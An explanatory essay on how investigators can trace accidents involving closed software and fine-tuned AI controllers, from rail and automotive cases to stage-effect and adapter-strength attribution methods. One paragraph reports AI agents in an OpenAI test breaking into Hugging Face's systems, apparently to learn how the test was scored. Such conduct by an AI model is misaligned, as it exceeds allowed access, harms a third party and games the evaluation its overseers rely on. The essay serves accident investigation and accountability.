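But nobody could check whether the database had been corrupted. A technician restoring the service had deleted its contents on the advice of the supplier's support engineer, and new entries had overwritten the event log. Neither company had told its staff what data to save first. RAIB could therefore identify database corruption only as the probable cause. It could not exclude another software fault, a problem with the power supply or electromagnetic interference.

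The design documents also had gaps. Ansaldo's designers relied on the signallers to check the screen after every restart, but no document stated that this check was useful only if the screen got its information by a separate route from the one that loaded the limits. The requirements for the whole system included updating the display continuously from the limits the signalling computer was actually using, but RAIB found no matching item in the more detailed requirements from which the programmers worked. The programmers were in a different country from the engineers who had written those requirements, and RAIB thought they had probably not known that separate routes were needed. Ansaldo could not produce any record that anyone had analysed what would happen if a single program stopped. RAIB could not establish why the formal search for hazards had missed this.

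Before a related system in France entered service, its designers removed this weakness by making the speed limits survive a restart. They did so for a practical reason, to do with who would have to check the limits afterwards. Neither Network Rail nor the independent assessor of the Welsh system knew about the change. Ansaldo knew, but thought the Welsh system did not need it because Ansaldo trusted the signallers' check.

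RAIB could still make useful recommendations. It told Hitachi to correct the design, which was unsafe regardless of what had stopped the program, and recommended a procedure for saving data before staff restore a failed system on the line. The regulator, ORR, recorded that procedure as implemented in May 2021 (*Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line*, 2021).

### Two readings of Toyota's throttle software

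In 2010, after drivers complained that their Toyotas had accelerated on their own, the US road safety regulator asked NASA to examine the cars' electronic throttle control. *Redaction in the 2011 NASA Report ‘NHTSA Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation’* (Anderson, 2011) states that the regulator wanted to know whether weaknesses in the system's design or construction could cause this. Toyota held the circuit diagrams and source code, and NASA's testing strategy depended on seeing them. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code. NASA's report, *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), appeared about nine months after the request.

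When the U.S. Department of Transportation announced the outcome, Transportation Secretary Ray LaHood said there was "no electronic-based cause" for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. NASA's finding was narrower. A critique written for the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2011) points out that NASA had mainly considered events in which the throttle opens wide without the driver's input, the brakes seem not to work, and the car records no fault code. NASA concluded that the electronics were not the likely cause of those events. This does not rule out the electronics as an unlikely cause of those events, or as a cause of other kinds of event.

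An expert hired by plaintiffs suing Toyota reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In his judgment, the code was of unreasonable quality and contained bugs that could cause unintended acceleration, and the safeguards against such bugs were inadequate. The throttle controller had two chips that each held software, a main processor and a second chip that monitored it (Koopman, 2014). The expert had the code for both, while NASA had not received the monitoring chip's code.

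Fuller access may have exposed the defect, but the two reviews also differed in other ways. One side in a lawsuit was paying the expert, and it is easier to find a bug that can open a throttle than to prove that it did so in a particular incident. Each side could cite months of work on the source code.

NASA's report was published with passages removed, so outsiders had little chance of settling the matter. Safety Research & Strategies complained that the regulator had made it extremely difficult for independent experts to work out how it and NASA had reached their conclusions. Confidential access can help an investigator reach a result that nobody else can check.

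### Two recent cases

The expert panel that investigated the Iberian blackout of April 2025 needed records from the national grid companies and from the owners of power stations and local networks. It reported refusals, late deliveries and missing data, but still identified several interacting causes. Investigators of a blackout can sometimes work around a missing record, because a disturbance on a power grid shows up in many companies' measurements. This is harder with a closed model, because one company usually holds all the records of its training.

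In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. OpenAI held the records of what its agents had done. Two outside organizations, METR and Redwood, used material supplied by OpenAI to write their own reports, which they published in August on the same day as OpenAI's. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files and that about 700 had joined the attack. It judged that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

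Seventy thousand messages and files are an unusually rich record. A controller that outputs only "open line A" leaves almost no such record unless the operator has it write out its reasoning and stores the result. The messages also mostly show what the agents did and were trying to do. Investigators would need different evidence, from before the test began, to find out which part of the agents' training had made them willing to attack another company. Outside investigators who work from a developer's selection of records also have no independent way of knowing what the developer left out.

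### How far closed models resemble closed code

The argument from these cases is that investigators have always depended on suppliers, who have usually helped, so closed models are nothing new and the same arrangement will work for them.

Like a model vendor, GE, Hitachi and Toyota held evidence that nobody else had. In two of the three cases, the supplier's engineers did most of the technical work, and outsiders had to decide how far to trust them.

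However, those suppliers were closer to their customers' work than a model vendor is likely to be. GE and Ansaldo sold control systems to utilities and railways. European railway standards gave Network Rail a role in writing the requirements for its signalling software, and it countersigned a safety report on GEST, although RAIB found that Network Rail had probably lacked the experience to do this well. A utility that buys access to a general-purpose model has no such role. The vendor finished training the model before the utility became a customer, and probably did not consider power lines when doing so.

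The comparison also assumes that once the supplier opens its files, somebody can find the fault in them. This is a reasonable assumption for code. A programmer who notices that two parts of a program can write to the same record at once knows this is wrong, even without having heard of a blackout. The programmer can then identify the faulty code, change it and run the program again.

A learned model may contain no such place. The invented controller's proposal to open line A came from a huge number of weights acting together, and no engineer chose any of them with line A in mind. The training program may have worked as intended. RAIB could also trace the Cambrian fault through documents, by looking for the step at which a requirement was lost. The vendor of a general-purpose model is unlikely to have a document specifying what the model should do with a power line on a hot day, so investigators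 would probably have no requirement to compare the controller's behaviour with.

This does not apply to everything in an AI controller. The fixed line rating in the invented utility's checking software is an ordinary code defect that an engineer could find in a morning. The vendor's training code can also have bugs. If one had swapped the good and bad answers in some of the raters' comparisons, a code audit might well reveal it. The difficulty arises when every program worked correctly and the data was unremarkable, but the model still learned something harmful.

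Defenders of the comparison can argue that code audits often fail to prove a cause too, and the cases give them some support. RAIB identified only a "probable" cause, and two expert reviews of Toyota's software contradicted each other. In the talk *Investigating Software Failures*, RAIB inspector Brown (2021) warns that finding one fault that matches the evidence does not rule out another. More explanations will fit the evidence when fewer records survive.

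The reply is right that software investigators have never had certainty, but in the Cambrian case they were uncertain about something less important. Although RAIB did not know what had stopped the program, it knew that a single stoppage would remove the speed limits and hide the fact that they were missing. A designer could correct that without learning what had happened in the database. In the invented case, investigators would be uncertain about the training itself, which is the part that needs repair.

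That would still be worth establishing. If the base model proposed unsafe openings on many simulated hot afternoons, other utilities could strengthen their checks or switch their controllers off, as staff on the Cambrian line adopted extra checks after restarts while waiting for a permanent solution. Repair would be harder than it was for GE, which could send a single correction to more than 100 utilities. If a vendor retrained its base model, each utility would normally have to repeat its fine-tuning and testing, because an adapter made for one set of weights may not work with another.

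A model's decision is easier to reproduce than a fault in code. Investigators can replay it in seconds, provided someone has kept the right version and software, whereas GE's engineers needed weeks to recreate a crash that depended on millisecond timing, and Hitachi had to build a replica of a control centre. Investigators can also test a model more realistically. Hitachi's engineers had to freeze parts of a running program, and Brown cautions that a fault introduced in this way counts only if something could have caused it in normal operation. Changing the temperature in a model's input raises no such doubt, because the new temperature might occur on a real day.

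The same access therefore helps investigators more in reproducing a decision and less in explaining where it came from. Even a vendor's complete training data and logs might contain no recognizable error.

### What investigators can do for themselves

Investigators also need people who can use the access they get. According to Brown, an accident inspector examining software has nothing physical to look at, finds the vocabulary unfamiliar, has no experience of developing software, and has no means of testing it independently.

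Brown's account also describes what an inspector can learn without being a programmer. User and maintenance manuals explain what each part of a system does and which logs it keeps, although they describe how the system appears to its users, which is not always how it works. The inspector can then compare logs to narrow the search. On the Cambrian line, GEST's log recorded the speed limits as loaded, but a separate maintenance log confirmed that the signalling computer did not have them. This discrepancy pointed to GEST before anyone had examined its code.

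An inspector could use the same method on the outer parts of an AI controller. If the operator's log recorded a temperature of 41°C but the text that reached the model gave 14, the inspector would have little reason to suspect the model first. But if the input was correct and the answer was wrong, there is no further log between the two to check. A machine-learning specialist would then need to design a fair set of test cases, run each one often enough to allow for chance, and judge whether the fine-tuning or the base model accounts for the results.

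Investigation bodies do not claim to have many people who could question a vendor about its model. In a compliance plan published in September 2025, the US National Transportation Safety Board listed "limited specialized AI talent within the agency" and a lack of resources to develop and maintain AI applications among its barriers (NTSB, 2025). The plan covers the board's own use of AI, for example in analysing transport data, and does not discuss how the board would investigate an accident that involved an AI system. It is therefore indirect evidence, but someone who can build and check a model for the board is also the kind of person who could question a vendor about one.

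The board plans to recruit and train staff, and to seek help from other agencies, universities and federally funded research centres. It wants people who know transport and have technical skill in AI. Outside help is normal in this work. The road safety regulator asked NASA for help, and Norway's accident investigators and a British rail industry body assisted RAIB on the Cambrian case. An agency that investigates AI controllers could get help from universities or from organizations such as METR.

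The investigating body would still need some expertise to direct the work. Hitachi's engineers proposed the first round of tests on GEST, and RAIB understood the results well enough to ask for a second. A model vendor could offer to run the recorded afternoon a few times at 41°C and report that the model usually did not open line A. An inspector would have to know that a few runs prove little, and which further tests to ask for.

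## What it means to say that one stage of training caused a decision

Suppose replay has shown that the controller in the invented case does tend to propose opening line A on a hot afternoon, and investigators want to know which stage of training caused this. *Who Gets Credit or Blame?* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) answers this numerically by estimating how the model's behaviour would have differed if the updates from a given stage had not occurred. This difference is called the stage effect.

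The definition uses potential outcomes, a framework in which statisticians define the effect of a treatment. A patient either takes a drug or does not, and the effect is the difference between the two outcomes, only one of which ever happens. Here the treatment is a stage of training, S. Write Y(1) for the finished model's behaviour, and Y(0) for its behaviour if training had skipped the updates in S and carried out all the others. The stage effect is

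$$\tau_S = Y(1) - Y(0)$$

Y can be any number that describes how the model behaves on a given input. Zhang and colleagues mostly use the log probability that the model assigns to the correct answer. For the controller, a natural choice is the probability that it proposes opening line A when given the August input. Investigators can measure Y(1) by replay, but they cannot observe Y(0) because the model it describes does not exist unless somebody trains it.

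Investigators also have to decide what "all the others" means. Chehade and Zhu, for example, sampled the pairs of plans for their preference training from a model that had already learned to imitate an optimizer. To find the effect of the imitation stage, an investigator could skip it and either reuse the recorded pairs or sample new ones from a model that had never learned to imitate. The new pairs would contain different plans, so the two methods would probably give different stage effects. Either method is defensible, but investigators have to state in their report which one they used.

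Chance affects training as well as the choice of tokens. Repeating a training run with the same data in a different random order produces a slightly different model. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) treats training as drawing one model from a range of possible models, and studies how removing some data would shift the whole range. Zhang and colleagues instead define the effect for the one model that exists. An accident investigation begins with that model, but investigators who recommend changing the data assume that the same thing would usually happen again. If they can retrain the model, they should do it several times.

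### Causes, fault and single examples

Accident investigators already use "cause" in nearly this sense. The European Union's rail agency, ERA, defines a *Causal Factor* as anything whose elimination would have prevented the occurrence "in all likelihood", and a *Contributing Factor* as anything that made the occurrence more likely but whose elimination would not have prevented it.

A stage effect can help place a stage in one category or the other. Suppose the controller makes the bad proposal with probability 0.60, and would have made it with probability 0.05 without fine-tuning. In 100 runs it makes about 60 bad proposals, compared with about five without fine-tuning. Even if those five are all among the 60, the other 55 (92%) would not have occurred without fine-tuning, which is close to "in all likelihood". If the probability without fine-tuning had been 0.50, the same arithmetic would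 guarantee this for only 10 of the 60, and "contributing factor" would be the safer description. International aviation rules separate the categories differently. IFALPA's *Removal of “Causes” in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), a position paper from the airline pilots' federation, quotes definitions under which anything whose absence would have reduced the probability of the accident is a contributing factor.

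The same aviation rules state that identifying a cause does not imply fault or liability, and this also applies to finding that a training stage had an effect. A utility could prepare its examples with great care and still find that fine-tuning had a large effect. Whether it was legally at fault depends on other things, such as what it knew, what it had promised and what it had a duty to check. More than one party can also be responsible for a stage. When an operator fine-tunes through a vendor's service, the operator supplies the examples and the vendor's software updates the model.

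Zhang and colleagues warn against treating their results as definitive evidence of individual fault, because a stage may reflect many earlier choices about data collection, labelling, infrastructure and deployment. Their wording invites some confusion on this point, since the paper's title mentions credit and blame and they call their estimate an accountability score.

A stage effect also differs from the influence of a single example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes that influence as how a prediction would change if somebody altered or removed the example. Researchers usually estimate this influence, but Speck and Shepard (2026) measured it in *Learned, Then Lost* by training 32 small language models from scratch. At update 200 of 9,536, they replaced one of the 256 rows of text in the batch for some of the models with a row containing a short passage.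 The models they compared were bit-for-bit identical up to that point.

Fifty updates after seeing a passage of ordinary prose, models predicted it measurably better than models that had not seen it, in all eight comparisons. By the end of training, Speck and Shepard could no longer detect the difference. An effect too small for their test may have remained, and a larger model might retain more. Still, a stage can teach a model a great deal even if removing any one example would change almost nothing, so failing to trace a decision to a single example does not rule out the stage as its cause.

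### Why fine-tuning and the base model can each account for nearly everything

Investigators would learn very little from skipping all of vendor training. A model with no pretraining produces random tokens and would almost never write "open line A", so the stage effect would be about 0.60, the entire probability. Vendor training would likewise account for nearly all of the probability of every good decision the controller had ever made.

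A more useful test is to replace the vendor's base model with another and repeat the fine-tuning. This measures the effect of choosing the vendor's model over the other one, rather than the effect of vendor training as such. Suppose investigators can do this and find the following probabilities of the bad proposal. The numbers are invented.

| | Without fine-tuning | After fine-tuning on the utility's examples |
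|---|---|---|
| Vendor's base model | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Another base model | 0.04 | 0.08 |

On the vendor's base model, the effect of fine-tuning is

$$0.60 - 0.05 = 0.55$$

For a fine-tuned controller, the effect of choosing the vendor's base model over the other one is

$$0.60 - 0.08 = 0.52$$

These add up to 1.07, but the whole difference between the actual controller and the other base model on its own is only 0.56 (0.60 − 0.04).

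The sum is too large because each effect depends on the presence of the other factor. Fine-tuning adds only 0.04 on the other base model, and choosing the vendor's base model adds only 0.01 when nobody fine-tunes it. The rest of the increase appears only when the two come together. This is the interaction:

$$0.60 - 0.05 - 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.51$$

The total of 0.56 therefore consists of 0.04 from fine-tuning alone, 0.01 from the choice of base model alone, and 0.51 from their interaction. Both 0.55 and 0.52 include that 0.51, so adding them counts it twice.

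An interaction like this could easily arise. Perhaps the vendor's base model has a strong tendency to act, but before fine-tuning it rarely proposes opening a line because it usually answers with questions or general advice. Fine-tuning teaches it to reply with a plan, but the utility's few hot-weather examples do not teach it when to leave the grid alone. The other base model learns the same format from the same examples, but it is more inclined to do nothing.

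Accident investigators are used to this pattern. ICAO, the United Nations' aviation agency, has noted that accidents happen only when several enabling factors come together. Medical statisticians calculate interactions in the same way, and *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses the same four-term expression. Machine-learning researchers have also begun to vary the base model deliberately. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes making some copies of a base model more likely to produce a chosen string of text and others almost incapable of producing it. The researchers could then give the copies the same reinforcement learning and see how the result depended on the starting point.

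The size of an interaction depends on the scale. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for medical researchers, explains that effects can be measured as differences or as ratios. In the invented case, the vendor's base model alone multiplies the risk by 1.25 and fine-tuning alone multiplies it by 2. If the two effects multiplied, the combined probability would be 0.04 × 1.25 × 2, or 0.10. The actual figure is six times that, so there is an interaction on either scale. If the four probabilities were instead 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.06, there would be an interaction of 0.02 on the difference scale and none on the ratio scale. Investigators should therefore publish all four probabilities. They should also remember the guide's warning that neither scale points to a particular mechanism.

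### The comparison an operator is most likely to make

Most operators will have only the top row of the table. They can test the base model and the fine-tuned model, and would see the probability rise from 0.05 to 0.60. That increase of 0.55 is correct. The same fine-tuning examples produced a probability of only 0.08 on another base model, but an operator without that result could easily conclude from the increase that the examples were bad and the base model was fine.

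That mistake would affect the recommendations. The utility might spend months correcting its examples, while other utilities that had fine-tuned the same base model on similar data received no warning. The vendor could truthfully report that its base model rarely made the bad proposal. A consultant who compared only the two fine-tuned controllers would see the difference of 0.52 and might make the opposite mistake and blame the base model alone.

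The same caution applies to crediting a stage of training with an improvement. Failed plans fell sharply after Chehade and Zhu fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini. This is strong evidence that the fine-tuning helped, but it does not show how much of the improvement depended on starting from that model.

Investigators who obtain all four models can measure the interaction fairly precisely. With 400 independent runs of each model, an interaction of 0.51 would have a margin of error of about 0.06 either way from chance in the models' answers. This margin does not include chance in training. If repeating the fine-tuning on the vendor's base model gave a probability of 0.35 instead of 0.60, the interaction would fall to 0.26. The result also depends on which other base model the investigators choose. If a third base model reached 0.50 after the same fine-tuning, there would be much more reason to suspect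 the utility's examples.

### What a fair split would mean

Somebody will probably ask for a single share for each party. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, provides one. Each factor's share is the average of what it adds to the result when the factors are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

Start with the other base model and no fine-tuning, at 0.04. If fine-tuning comes first, it adds 0.04, and switching to the vendor's base model then adds 0.52. If the switch comes first, it adds 0.01, and fine-tuning then adds 0.55. The averages are

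$$\text{fine-tuning: } \frac{0.04 + 0.55}{2} = 0.295 \qquad \text{base model: } \frac{0.52 + 0.01}{2} = 0.265$$

These do add up to 0.56. Each factor receives what it contributes alone plus half of the interaction.

The equal division of the interaction comes from the rule, not from a discovery about the model. The table does not show that fine-tuning contributed slightly more than half of what happened when the two combined. If the utility removed the fine-tuning, the risk would fall by 0.55, not 0.295. The split also does not mean that the utility bears 53% of the fault. A court might reasonably give the vendor a larger share for failing to disclose a known tendency, or the utility a larger share for failing to test its controller in hot weather.

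The undivided effects are more useful for safety recommendations because they show that changing either factor would bring the probability below 0.10. Investigators can then recommend whichever change is quicker or more reliable.

### Estimating a stage effect without retraining

Retraining is the most direct way to find out what a model would have done without a stage, but it is expensive, especially for an early stage, because every later stage has to run again. Zhang and colleagues (International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) estimate the effect from records of the original training run.

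The method follows the arithmetic of training. At each update k, the training program takes a batch of examples and calculates the gradient G<sub>k</sub>, which shows how the model's error would respond to a small change in each weight. It then updates a velocity v, which carries over part of the previous update, and the weights θ:

$$v_{k+1} = \mu v_k + G_k + \lambda\theta_k \qquad \theta_{k+1} = \theta_k - \eta_k v_{k+1}$$

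The learning rate η<sub>k</sub> sets the step size, μ sets how much velocity carries over, and λ pulls the weights gently towards zero.

To begin, the method needs the saved trajectory, meaning the weights and velocity at every update. From these it can calculate exactly what one update t changed at the time, by subtracting the values before the update from the values after it:

$$w_{t+1} = \begin{pmatrix} \theta_{t+1} - \theta_t \\ v_{t+1} - v_t \end{pmatrix}$$

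Skipping update t would have left the model this far from where it actually was. Every later update then changes the gap, because a model in a slightly different position calculates slightly different gradients. The method approximates each of these changes by multiplying the gap by a matrix:

$$w_{k+1} \approx M_k w_k \qquad M_k = \begin{pmatrix} I - \eta_k(H_k + \lambda I) & -\eta_k\mu I \\ H_k + \lambda I & \mu I \end{pmatrix}$$

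Here I is the identity matrix, and H<sub>k</sub>, the Hessian, describes how the gradient changes as the weights move.

In a model with a single weight, no velocity and no pull towards zero, the matrix is just the number 1 − ηH. If the learning rate is 0.1 and H is 2, each update multiplies the gap by 0.8. Only 11% of the gap is left after ten updates, so later training has largely erased the effect. If H is −1 and the learning rate is the same, each update multiplies the gap by 1.1, and after 100 updates it is almost 14,000 times as large.

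At the end of training, the method has an estimate, E<sub>t</sub>, of how much update t changed the final weights. It multiplies this by the gradient of the behaviour γ that the investigator wants to explain, on input x, and adds up the results for all the updates in the stage:

$$\hat\tau_S = \sum_{t \in S} \nabla_\theta\gamma(x, \theta_K)^\top E_t$$

The values of E<sub>t</sub> do not depend on the input or behaviour being investigated, so once somebody has calculated them, investigators can ask about the August afternoon, then about a cooler day or a different line, with little extra work.

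The method's estimate for skipping two stages is always the sum of their separate estimates, so it cannot detect an interaction between them. If skipping one stage lowered a probability of 0.60 by 0.55 and skipping another lowered it by 0.52, the method would estimate a drop of 1.07 for skipping both, although the probability could not fall by more than 0.60. Investigators can use the estimates to choose which stage to examine first, but they need retrained models to fill in a table like the one above.

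### Why early stages are harder

Each multiplication is an approximation that works only while the gap is small. Zhang and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting error, which is the gap between the true stage effect and the estimate:

$$\text{error} \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, L_\gamma\, D_S^2 \exp(2\eta\Lambda R)$$

D<sub>S</sub> is the combined size of the stage's updates. L<sub>γ</sub> mainly reflects how quickly the curvature of the error changes, and η is the highest learning rate. Λ measures how unstable training is, meaning how fast a small gap can grow. R is the number of updates from the start of the stage to the end of all training.

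The exponential term arises for the same reason as the growth in the one-weight example, because the possible error compounds if every update can multiply a gap by slightly more than one. If ηΛ is 0.001, the exponential term is about 7 with 1,000 updates between the start of the stage and the end of training, and about 485 million with 10,000. The bound assumes the worst at every update, so the true error may be far smaller, but the bound offers almost no assurance about an early stage. It is especially weak for pretraining, which comes first and whose many updates make D<sub>S</sub> large.

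The proof does not quite cover the method as Zhang and colleagues define it. When a stage contains several updates, the formula carries the effect of each one through the later updates in that stage, even though the imagined run skips those updates too. The proof leaves out this step. This makes no difference for a single update, but for a whole stage the published formula can have an error that the bound does not include.

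Other experiments support the general conclusion about early training. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that even extremely small disturbances near the start of training reliably made otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity faded rapidly. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, tested related estimates for single examples in small image classifiers. The errors grew with the learning rate and the amount of training remaining, while estimates for examples near the end were almost perfectly ranked. Two of the researchers also worked on the stage method, so this support is not entirely independent.

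### How the estimates compared with retraining

Zhang and colleagues checked their estimates by actually retraining models with one stage left out. They used three sets of data, with three stages of training in each:

- CelebA contains photographs of celebrities. An image model learned to recognize blonde hair, using 1,000 different photographs in each stage.
- CivilComments contains public comments. A version of Google's Gemma 3 language model learned to recognize toxic ones, from comments mentioning a religious identity in stage 1, a racial identity in stage 2 and a gender identity in stage 3.
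- The chest X-rays came from the United States in stage 1, Spain in stage 2 and Vietnam in stage 3. An image model learned to recognize an enlarged heart from 1,000 images in each stage.

For each test item, they compared the estimated stage effect with the effect they found by retraining. The table gives the correlations, where 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Data | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
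|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Chest X-rays | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.74 |

The CelebA results improve from stage to stage, as expected from the bound, but in the X-ray results the last stage did worst on test images from each of the three countries, with correlations between 0.68 and 0.81. This does not contradict the bound, which limits the error without predicting it and also depends on the size of the updates and the curvature. But an investigator cannot assume that an estimate is good because the stage came last. An older method that Zhang and colleagues adapted for comparison also did worst on this stage, at 0.70, so the difficulty may lie more in the stage than in their formula.

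The X-ray test should have been easy, because Zhang and colleagues trained only the final layer of a model already trained on ordinary photographs, for only 40 updates per stage. In all three datasets, they started with a pretrained model and removed only later stages, so the results provide no direct evidence about pretraining.

Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size, which investigators need to know. If every estimate were half the true effect, the correlation would still be 1. A high correlation shows that the method can rank decisions by how much a stage affected them, but not that the effect on line A was 0.55 rather than 0.28.

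In a more practical test of the method, Zhang and colleagues divided the hair-colour training into ten stages and scored how much each had taught the model to rely on gender, which is linked to hair colour in the photographs. Retraining without the two highest-scoring stages reduced the model's reliance on gender, while retraining without the lowest-scoring stage increased it. They found the same pattern in the comments. The scores therefore identified stages worth removing, although the team still had to retrain to confirm this.

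The method is less informative when harmful examples are spread evenly across batches. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues planted examples designed to make an image model give a chosen wrong answer. The scores clearly identified the batches of planted examples when these were kept separate from normal ones, but no batch stood out when every batch contained some of both.

### What the method requires, and its limits for large models

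The method requires the trajectory, the optimizer states (here, the velocities) and the training settings. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it might be possible to reconstruct a trajectory from major checkpoints when records are missing, but they did not test this.

Recording has to happen during training, and the time it adds varies greatly. Training with full recording took roughly three to four times as long as ordinary training for a small image model, and five to six times as long for a larger one. For language models fine-tuned with an adapter, recording added only 10 to 20% to the training time, because the program had to record only the adapter. An operator that fine-tunes a downloaded model could therefore record its own stage without making training much longer. An operator that uses a vendor's service cannot record the updates itself, and only the vendor can record the training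 that the vendor does.

The calculation is also very large. For a model with a billion weights, the full matrix M<sub>k</sub> would have two billion rows and two billion columns. Engineers can approximate it by treating each layer separately or by considering only the adapter, but this leaves out some interactions between weights. The largest model in the timing tests had 410 million weights, including 788,000 in the adapter. Zhang and colleagues say it remains an open question whether the method can work for large-scale models.

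Large language models differ from these test cases in training as well as size. The method assumes the update rule given above, but most modern models use AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight separately. Deng and colleagues measured how much the choice of rule matters when estimating the effects of single examples. On a Llama model with a billion weights, at the lowest learning rate they tried, estimates that assumed a simpler rule had a correlation of 0.33 with the results of retraining, compared with 0.67 for estimates that followed AdamW. At the highest learning rate, the correlations were 0.16 and 0.28. The stage method already accounts for velocity and the pull towards zero, so it might lose less accuracy than the simpler rule did.

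Vendors' later training often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own answers. Skipping some updates would change the answers it learned from afterwards, and those different answers cannot be recovered from a recorded trajectory. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) reports that researchers have validated estimates of this general kind mostly on fixed data, and that nobody has established whether they work for reinforcement learning. In its experiments, which used a behaviour the researchers had planted, an estimate could appear to succeed by detecting how fluent an answer was rather than whether it contained the behaviour.

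A vendor that overcame all these problems could calculate scores for its own training stages and offer them to investigators. Zhang and colleagues warn that a developer might disclose only the favourable results. Investigators could not recalculate the scores without the trajectory, so they would at least need to choose the inputs and ask for the score of every stage.

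## What the fine-tuning stage alone can show

Investigators can usually examine the operator's fine-tuning without the vendor's help, because the operator has the training examples and can often repeat the training. How much they learn depends on what else they can access. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes three settings for training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output.

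- *Training algorithm available*: investigators can train the model again on different subsets of the examples and compare the results.
- *Checkpoints available*: they cannot repeat the training, but they have saved weights or gradients and settings such as the learning rate, so they can trace an example's effect through the run.
- *Final model only*: they have the finished weights and no record of how training produced them.

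All three settings assume that investigators have the training examples. Investigators rarely have the vendor's examples, so these methods apply to the operator's fine-tuning but not to the vendor's training. An operator that fine-tunes a downloaded model has the training algorithm for that stage. An operator that fine-tunes through a vendor's service fits none of the three settings well, because it can have the same training run again, unlike someone who has only the final model, but it never sees the weights.

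### Running the base model on the accident input

The simplest test is to send the August input to the base model and the fine-tuned model several hundred times each, and count the proposals to open line A. Investigators only need to be able to send requests to both models. The result is evidence of the overall effect of fine-tuning on this base model, for example that it raised the probability of the bad proposal from 0.05 to 0.60. An operator that fine-tuned in two rounds, as Chehade and Zhu did, and kept the intermediate model could test all three versions to see in which round the probability rose.

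The base model's low figure can mislead, because a reply that asks a question or gives general advice counts as not opening line A. Suppose that in 1,000 runs the base model proposes opening the line 50 times, recommends opening nothing 20 times, and gives general advice 930 times. The fine-tuned model proposes opening the line 600 times, recommends opening nothing 350 times, and gives some other answer 50 times. Among the replies that make a choice, the base model opens the line in 71% (50 of 70) and the fine-tuned model in 63% (600 of 950). With only 70 replies, the base model's rate could be off by about 11 percentage points, so the two rates may well be equal. In this example, fine-tuning taught the model to choose, but the model probably already preferred opening the line.

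Investigators should therefore publish both the raw counts and the counts among usable replies. They can get more usable replies from the base model by describing the format in the prompt and adding a few worked examples, though the examples may affect the model's choice.

Sometimes the base model cannot take the same input as the fine-tuned one. *Machine learning-guided real-time AC optimal transmission switching* (2026) describes a network that ranks possible line openings. To build it, the developers fine-tuned GridSFM, the small open grid model, on solved cases that included grids with one line removed. They also added an input that is 1 when a line is in service and 0 when it is off. The original GridSFM lacks this input, so investigators would have to delete the line from the grid description before running the base model. They would also do better to compare rankings than cost estimates,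 because the developers trained the network to distinguish good openings from poor ones even when its cost estimates are imperfect.

An operator with saved checkpoints can run the same test on each one to see when the bad proposal first appeared. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning*, the reference page for its service, covers checkpoints of hosted training jobs. But if a service saves one checkpoint per pass through the data, training has already used every example by the first checkpoint, so the timing would not identify the examples responsible.

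### Turning the adapter down

If the fine-tuning produced an adapter, investigators who have the weights can reduce its strength as well as remove it. Write θ<sub>0</sub> for the base model's weights and Δθ for the changes that the adapter makes to them. The model can then run at any setting α:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \theta_0 + \alpha\,\Delta\theta$$

At α = 1 this is the controller as the operator deployed it, and at α = 0 it is the base model. Removing the adapter therefore repeats the comparison above on the same machine and serving software, so investigators can rule out both as explanations for the difference.

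Investigators can learn more by testing the adapter at intermediate strengths. If the probability of the bad proposal climbs steadily, from 0.05 with no adapter to 0.35 at half strength and 0.60 at full strength, the fault is probably a broad effect of the fine-tuning. If the probability instead stays near 0.05 until the adapter strength α reaches 0.9 and then jumps, the controller was close to a threshold, and another run of the same training might have ended on the other side of it. This evidence is only suggestive, because no training run produced the half-strength model. Investigators should also check how many of that model's answers are still in the right format.

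The test requires either the base weights and the adapter, or a host willing to run it. Microsoft states that its hosted service fine-tunes models by low-rank adaptation, the most common way of making an adapter, so its engineers could reduce the adapter's strength if an investigator asked. Some hosts are more open. *How to fine-tune your custom model*, from the cloud company Nebius, explains how customers can download the checkpoints its service produces for them.

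Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, used adapter strength to find out which words in the training data an adapter had learned most from. They took a Llama model that other researchers had fine-tuned on incorrect medical advice, after which it also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. They ran 6,849 training examples through it with the adapter at 0, 0.25 and 1, and recorded the probability of every token in the answers. A token's score is the gain in its log probability:

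$$s_i = \log p_{\alpha=1}(w_i) - \log p_{\alpha=0}(w_i)$$

Five percent of the tokens accounted for 32% of the total gain. Medical terms were rare among the tokens that gained most, while words expressing unwarranted certainty, such as "completely" and "perfectly", were overrepresented. In a Qwen model, this overrepresentation largely disappeared once Masud and Parvez controlled for the tendency of less predictable words to gain more.

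These scores take little compute because they require no gradients. They would add little for a controller that answers with a single line number, which has few tokens to distinguish. They could be more useful if the operator had trained the model to write out its reasons, since investigators could then see whether fine-tuning had mainly reinforced a phrase such as "no risk of overload". Showing that a token caused the behaviour would still require training without it, because a gain in probability does not establish cause.

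### Scoring the examples by influence

The utility's fine-tuning data may contain hundreds or thousands of examples, and investigators need some way to choose which ones to test. An influence score estimates how a behaviour would change if training had given one example slightly more weight. Write γ(x, θ) for the behaviour on input x, such as the log probability of "open line A" on the August afternoon, and ℓ(z, θ) for the model's error on training example z. The score is

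$$s(z) = -\,\nabla_\theta \gamma(x,\theta)^\top\,(H+\varepsilon I)^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)$$

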